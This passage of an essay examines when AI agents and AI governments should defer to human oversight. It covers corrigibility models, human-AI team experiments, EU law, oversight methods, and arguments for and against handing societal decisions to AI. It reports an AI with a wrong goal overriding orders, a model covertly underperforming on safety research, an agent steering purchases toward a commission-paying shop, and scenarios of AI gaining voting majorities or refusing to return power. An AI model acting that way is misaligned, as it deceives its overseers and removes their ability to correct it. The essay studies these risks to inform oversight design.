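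An incomplete picture of the user can have the same effect. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models an AI that receives orders from a fallible human and works out from them what the human values. If the AI's model includes everything the human might care about, the AI can do better by sometimes disobeying than by following every order. But if the model leaves something out, the AI disobeys more than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. For example, an AI that doesn't know about the user's ageing parent will treat the user's refusal of a good job in another city as a mistake.

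As a precaution, Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the AI always obeys and records how often the orders make sense given the values it can represent. If many don't, its model of the person's values is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders improved results when the model was incomplete and did no harm in the long run when it was complete. They think AI systems should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should "err on the side of obedience" until their models of people are better.

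### Wrong goals

An AI that has misjudged what its user wants can learn from being stopped, because the user's refusal is evidence that the action was a bad idea. But the refusal doesn't give the AI a reason to change its plan if it has the wrong goal. It may correctly predict that the user will object and still calculate that going ahead is better by its own standard.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage a programming error can do when the AI doesn't allow for it. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In one example, an AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's values. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has misplaced a minus sign, making the AI count the possible loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The AI doesn't know that this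 could have happened. In half of those cases the risky option is in fact worth −50, and the AI takes it whatever the human orders. This 5% chance of losing 50 subtracts 2.5 from the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human would be better off without the AI.

Carey then supposes that developers make the AI stop whenever it is ordered to, without weighing whether stopping is a good idea. The human can order the safe option and stop the AI if it starts on the risky one. This is worth 1 if the goal is right and 0 if it is wrong, or 0.9 on average. It requires developers to get one small piece of software right, instead of everything the AI believes about human values.

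The possibility of a wrong goal also changes the 95% example. Suppose the developer sees a 2% chance that the AI's goal is wrong in a way that makes its chosen action cost the user 100. The human errs 10% of the time. The AI takes its own goal for granted, so it values acting at 9 and asking at 8.5, and sees no reason to ask. The developer's figures are different:

acting at once: 0.98 × 9 − 0.02 × 100 = 6.82

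asking first: 0.98 × 8.5 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 100 = 8.13.

On these figures, the AI should ask a human even if the human errs twice as often as the AI expects to. Asking would remain worthwhile until the human's error rate reached about 21%. The calculation assumes that the human spots the effects of a wrong goal as often as they spot ordinary mistakes. Asking a human who never spotted those effects would make outcomes slightly worse.

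Developers therefore have a reason not to let the AI calculate for itself whether to defer to humans. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds in deference by ranking it above the task, so that no expected benefit from the task can outweigh it. Some companies have written similar priorities into their models' rules. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

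Anthropic's January 2026 constitution likewise prioritizes not undermining human oversight, partly because imperfect training could give a model bad values without the model being aware of it. A model can accept shutdown without obeying every order, so the pension agent could still openly decline a task.

### How well people check AI

In most experiments on human-AI teams, a person sees an AI's answer and then makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The team beat both by 0.46 when the human was better alone, but adding a human lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

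One of the experiments they cite used the same method and an equally accurate AI for two very different tasks.

| Correct answers | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has got it wrong. If so, human checking helps least when the AI is the better chooser.

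Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but generative AI has not changed the pattern. As of October 2026, AI agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI for *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone by 0.35. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, although other differences between the studies might explain this. The researchers checked only small samples of the AI agents' work, so they may have missed some papers that the agents misread.

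People might check AI better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. In conditions where the AI explained its answers, human–AI teams with this feedback tended to do better than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.30, while teams without it tended to do worse, by 0.31. No experiment directly compared teams with and without feedback, so it is uncertain whether feedback caused the difference. Few personal decisions provide feedback this promptly.

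Reviewers sometimes accept an AI's wrong suggestions and sometimes reject its correct ones. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested assistance on questions the AI was unsure about. Showing people the AI's leading answers raised their accuracy by 17 points where the AI was right, but by only 5 points, possibly by chance, where it was wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), however, both American military cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

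In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) concludes that people should sometimes give up the final say. He argues that they mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore an AI's advice when they most need it. He thinks they should commit in advance to following the advice, and that other people may make this commitment for them if they won't. Imposing the commitment is most plausible for a bank clerk or an official, whose decisions affect somebody else. When the decision concerns a user's own life, imposing it would be hard paternalism.

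None of these results measures how well people guard against an AI with the wrong goals. The experiments need tasks with agreed correct answers and an AI designed to find them, so people can only correct its estimates. In the hotel review task, human involvement led to four fewer correct answers in every hundred. The experiments don't show how often human involvement would catch a wrong goal, because all the systems were designed only to spot fake reviews.

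### What the law requires

European law gives people some right to human review, mainly of decisions that organisations make about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank may not refuse someone a loan in this way unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign off on the result.

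Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Companies will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026, but a regulation postponing it came into force on July 27, Cooley reports. It will now apply to these systems from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to AI built into products from August 2, 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Even then, an agent that orders groceries or searches for flats is unlikely to count as high-risk, so its user will have to arrange any oversight themselves.

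A legal right to intervene is of little use to someone who can't tell when to use it. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an effective overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. A tired clerk with an override button and four hundred cases to review has only the power. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, complains that the AI Act ignores whether overseers will have the skill, attention or motivation for the job. That is a little unfair, because Article 26 requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But training doesn't keep people attentive all day, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that when the AI does the work, overseers lose the practice they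 need to stay competent.

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human review can do harm. Many policies let a government use an algorithm as long as a person has some control over the final decision. If that person can't catch the algorithm's errors, the policy reassures the public without protecting anyone, and the person may take the blame for the errors. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify that choice and produce evidence that people can oversee the algorithm. Evidence from human-AI teams supports this requirement, since reviewers often make the results worse than the algorithm's alone.

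### Forms of oversight

A user can oversee an agent without approving each of its actions. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a small mistake by a fast agent can spread through many systems before anyone notices. From fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they describe people who audit an agent's work afterwards, monitor it live or steer it as it works. Monitoring and steering take up much of the time that delegation was supposed to save. The table compares approval of each action with some methods that need less constant attention.

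| Form of oversight | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Actions that look wrong to the user | Mistakes that look reasonable, and good options the agent never proposed | Time for every action, and attention that fades |
| Spending limits | Any single large payment | Many small losses, and harm that doesn't involve money | The occasional good offer above the limit |
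| Delayed or reversible actions | Mistakes that come to light in time | Mistakes that appear later | Offers that expire, and the trouble of undoing things |
| Sampled audits | Faults that the agent repeats | Rare disasters | An hour or two, and enough knowledge to judge the sample |
| Periodic renewal | Instructions that no longer suit the user | Anything that goes wrong between renewals | A yearly review, and an interruption if the user forgets |

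Approving each action is a poor use of time when the actions are small. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a year, and 2% of them are mistakes that cost $20 each, for a total of $400. Approving every action would take almost 17 hours at a minute each. Even a user who caught every mistake and never blocked a good action would save only about $24 an hour, and the experiments suggest that real users would do much worse. Approval makes more sense for selling a house, where an hour spent on the contract could prevent a loss of $60,000.

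A spending limit caps what an agent can spend even if the user has no idea whether it is choosing well. An agent limited to $100 a week can't spend more than $5,200 in a year, whatever its goal. But it could still spend all of that on slightly worse groceries from a shop that pays the agent's maker a commission. It could also send a message that ends a friendship, which the limit wouldn't prevent because sending a message is free.

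Audits are better at finding repeated faults like the commission. If the agent favours the paying shop in 10% of its 1,000 actions, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one case, though the user still has to recognise it, perhaps by comparing prices elsewhere. If only one of the 1,000 actions was disastrous, the sample has a 5% chance of including it, and the audit comes too late to prevent the harm. Checking the quality of work also matters, because an agent can do badly without taking any action that a user would refuse. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a model that did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

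A delay helps only if someone looks at the action before it takes effect, or if the mistake soon becomes obvious. Shoppers in the EU can return most things they buy online within 14 days, so an agent that orders the wrong coat does little harm. But a flat in a crowded city may be taken within the hour, so the user may have to approve the application at once or let the agent apply alone.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human attention as a limited resource and models when to use it. The off-switch calculation suggests using it on actions that could do serious and permanent harm, because even a fallible human is worth asking about those. For small purchases, a limit and an occasional audit are usually enough. Both approaches can apply to the same agent, which might buy groceries freely but need approval before it signs anything lasting more than a year.

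Periodic renewal is most useful for standing authority, which a user can easily forget having granted. Because people tend to stick with defaults, the authority should lapse unless the user renews it. The agent could keep paying existing bills after a lapse, so that a forgotten renewal doesn't cut off the electricity. At each renewal, the user can reread the instructions and decide whether they still describe what they want, even if the agent is far better at choosing an energy supplier.

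## Should societies hand their largest decisions to AI?

A user can take decisions back from an AI agent by letting its authority lapse, and nobody else has to agree. If a parliament lets an AI system set the national pension age, the system's decisions apply to people who voted against the idea, to children and to people not yet born. A citizen who dislikes the results can't dismiss the system and can escape it only by emigrating, which won't help if other countries have done the same. Consent justified many of a user's own delegations, but a large part of the population hasn't given it here. If AI systems also come to run the courts and the army, nobody may be able to correct a mistake, and the loss from permanent mistakes could outweigh every other term in the break-even rule.

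### The case for handing over

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The blogger expects them to be more virtuous than people, because developers can aim directly for morality, while evolution did not select for it. They could also be far more intelligent, and so better at problems like dividing the resources of space without a wasteful race. If technology advances very quickly, some dangers may need a response before any human committee could meet.

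Bentham's Bulldog has in mind AI systems that would change their values in response to good moral arguments. Nearly every past society did things that now seem monstrous, such as torturing prisoners, so a system built to preserve today's values would probably preserve some terrible mistakes. One of these may be indifference to the suffering of wild animals. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people would ignore an AI that told them this suffering mattered a great deal, and so rejects a permanent arrangement in which humans decide after consulting AI, comparing a human veto to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

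But anyone can check Carlsen's record because the rules of chess determine who has won, whereas no rule determines whether a country was right to put wild animals' interests above those of its farmers. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers disagree about the questions the AI would have to settle, so their approval would be better evidence that it argues well than that its conclusions are true.

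The writer also makes some rough guesses about what is at stake. A future without any moral direction would have less than a tenth of the value of one that followed a sensible compromise between moral theories, which in turn would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. If the undirected future is worth 1, the best is therefore worth more than 100. At exactly 100, even a 1% chance of the best future would be as good as the undirected one for certain, provided that a failed handover was worth 0. But an AI with bad values could use the same powers to create suffering on an enormous scale. If failure is worth −100, a handover with a chance p of success is better only when

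100p − 100(1 − p) > 1,

which requires p to be above 50.5%. The case for handing over therefore depends as much on how bad a failure could be as on how good success would be.

Bentham's Bulldog does not want to hand over power yet, and sets six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, from how it behaves when it could misbehave or from studying its internal workings |
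| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in finding moral truths, and a willingness to hold views that people don't |
| No lock-in | Values that the AI will go on revising |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Immense superiority to humans before it takes over most decisions |
| Testing | Good low-stakes decisions first, such as running a company, then a period of making high-stakes ones together with people |

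Current systems don't meet these conditions. The writer says today's models lack coherence, and the OpenAI model that covertly did worse work on safety research would fail the alignment condition. Two of the conditions also partly conflict. If an AI continues to revise its values after the handover, evidence that it was aligned beforehand becomes less and less informative about its current values.

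### Votes for machines

Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that a handover would disenfranchise humanity by arguing that most future minds will probably be digital, and that keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise them. Societies could hand over power by giving AI systems political rights and letting them become the majority, much as each generation gradually takes over from the last. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe, since few people have plans for it. The writer also doubts that taking part in decisions is valuable in itself, since hardly anyone objects that children can't vote.

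The first reply works only if AI systems are conscious or have some other claim to political rights, and nobody knows whether they do. Even if they do, developers can copy them, so in a country with 50 million human voters, a company that could afford to run 51 million copies of one model would control a majority of the votes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which robots become legal persons and humans end up as a minority of voters with little political power. Bentham's Bulldog would guard against such power grabs by regulating who may create AI systems, or by requiring models from several rival companies to agree on a plan. But rival models trained on similar data may make the same errors, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence for the plan. Dividing the universe would leave humans with the solar system only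 as long as the AI systems honoured the deal.

### Losing influence without a takeover

A society could also hand over its largest decisions without choosing to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. This dependence protects people even when they don't try to influence institutions by voting or boycotting. If AI systems replace people one task at a time, that protection could disappear even if no AI seizes power and each replacement seems sensible.

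In the American economy, wages have long made up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70%. People can buy things because their work earns them money. If AI does most of the work, they lose that income. Companies that keep people in charge may also lose to faster rivals, as in the delegation game. Kulveit and his colleagues describe two possible results. People might remain comfortable while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, or AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities.

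Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people who earn no wages can still own things. If AI systems own nothing, all the income they generate goes to human shareholders, and if they earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50%. Davidson therefore expects wealth to become concentrated among a few people rather than pass out of human ownership altogether. This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose economic power, but it relies on the state to protect property and collect taxes. A speaker on Robert Wiblin's podcast compares the future owners of a machine economy to kings who nominally owned everything but became figureheads.

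Culture has also depended on people. A belief that led all its followers to starve would die out with them, which has limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems can increasingly write, recommend and respond to cultural works, so a harmful idea might spread without healthy human followers. Davidson replies that people with money would still decide what to pay for, and that people would see which habits ruined others and copy whoever was flourishing. That may happen when the damage is visible, but people in the sycophancy experiments preferred the chatbot that flattered them, so demand is an unreliable safeguard against subtler harm.

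Governments with large oil revenues depend less on taxing their citizens, and political scientists have found that they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite while giving everyone else little say. Kulveit and colleagues fear that taxes on AI companies would have the same effect. Autonomous weapons might also obey an order to fire on a crowd that human soldiers could refuse. Davidson accepts much of this, but doubts that the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would also lose control if their AI systems were aligned. He argues that they would be few enough to coordinate and that truthful AI advisers would warn them. He guesses that all of humanity losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. For most citizens, though, losing their influence to a few hundred people would be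 nearly as bad as losing it to machines.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will have money again, but they will rely on a government that no longer needs them.

People may resist these changes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. He mentions the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He also expects countries to diverge, partly because worker protections are stronger in the European Union than in the United States. The kings in the podcast's comparison did not all give up power quietly either. Charles I of England was executed after fighting a civil war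 over his powers.

This makes a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness less likely. But the screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed them to write scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of dependence to disappear. A strike by people whose work an AI can already do would put little pressure on their employer. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, when it may still seem unnecessary. Davidson suggests that people can wait and respond to problems as they emerge, which is reasonable only if they keep enough bargaining power to respond.

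### Does it matter who decides?

Philosophers disagree about whether anything would be wrong with AI rule if the AI governed better and everyone were richer, healthier and safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one can defend democracy by its results or by values in the method itself, such as treating citizens as equals. One can also think democracy is the best system without thinking anyone has a duty to obey it.

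The philosopher David Estlund calls rule by the wise "epistocracy" and warns against moving from "you know better" to "you may give me orders". Kenneth Himma made a similar point about the fund manager, but it has more force here because people under an AI government can't ignore its advice. Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By this standard, citizens need some control over an AI government however well it treats them.

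Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, thinks that the most popular objections to rule by the wise fail when the ruler is an AI, but defends another objection, that a people needs the chance to achieve something morally as a group. If a country abolishes slavery after decades of argument, its people have achieved something that they would not have achieved if an AI had ordered abolition. This is Mill's argument about individual choice applied to a whole people. It is hard to accept in urgent cases, because no slave should have to wait another thirty years for freedom so that the rest of the country can achieve abolition itself.

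People who judge governments only by results argue that if an AI could prevent a war that would kill millions, it seems perverse to refuse because voters would rather make the decision themselves. Thomas Mulligan also argues that Estlund's requirement, that a form of government be justifiable to all reasonable people, would rule out democracy too, since some reasonable people object to it. However, Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that people must be able to tell when an AI government is failing, so they need measures of success that they can trust. If only the AI understands whether those measures capture what matters, people can't use them to check the AI. Even citizens who care only about results therefore have a reason to want human control, at least until someone solves this problem.

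### Could a society take its decisions back?

Bentham's Bulldog calls electing representatives a kind of handover, and voters do already leave most decisions to other people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Voters who elect a bad government can usually replace it in a few years. *Reimagining Democracy* (2025) describes a system that would be even easier to reverse, in which people lend their votes to representatives and can reassign them on any day.

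A simple calculation shows how much reversibility can be worth. Suppose human government is worth 1 point a year, good AI government 2 and bad AI government 0. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that the AI is good, and that after 20 years people will know for certain whether it is. The table compares three plans over 1,000 years.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Hand over now, permanently | 0.9 × 2 × 1,000 = 1,800 |
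| Wait 20 years, then hand over only if the AI is good | 20 + (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) × 980 = 1,882 |
| Hand over now, and take power back after 20 years if the AI is bad | 0.9 × 2 × 20 + (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) × 980 = 1,898 |

A reversible handover is best, followed by waiting, then a permanent handover. But waiting is also dangerous, as the argument about speed from Bentham's Bulldog suggests. An immediate handover would be better than waiting, even if nobody could reverse it, if human government had more than about a 4.4% chance of ending in a permanent catastrophe worth 0 during those 20 years.

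Much therefore depends on whether people could take power back. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a legal process for this, comparable to a constitutional convention, if the handover comes early. But the writer also says that a full handover would eventually give AI systems control of the legal system. An AI with good values would presumably respect a decision to remove it, but people would most need the process to work if the AI had bad values, and then it might not comply. The writer replies, correctly, that human rule can lock in terrible institutions too. But people who keep power can still hand it over later, whereas once they have given it up, they depend on the AI to return it.

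Elections work because a defeated president has to leave once officials and soldiers stop obeying, and because the winner is able to do the job. Rost describes similar checks on central banks, which publish their reasoning, answer legislators' questions and have leaders politicians can replace. If a bank explains itself badly, legislators can still see that inflation is too high and appoint someone else. Rost expects these checks to fail together for an AI far more capable than its overseers, because each requires people who can judge the AI's work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people would gradually lose the expertise to challenge the AI's decisions, so they might keep the right to vote but have little idea how to govern without it.

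People can notice some failures, such as prices doubling or hospitals turning patients away, without understanding the decisions behind them. They would find it much harder to judge a policy whose effects take fifty years to appear, or statistics that the AI collects. A parliament that wanted help setting the pension age could therefore let an AI recommend one, have independent statisticians check the figures, and require a new vote every five years to continue the arrangement. It would also have to keep employing officials who could do the work themselves. An AI that commanded the police could ignore that vote, so a parliament that wants to be able to change its mind should keep the police under human command.
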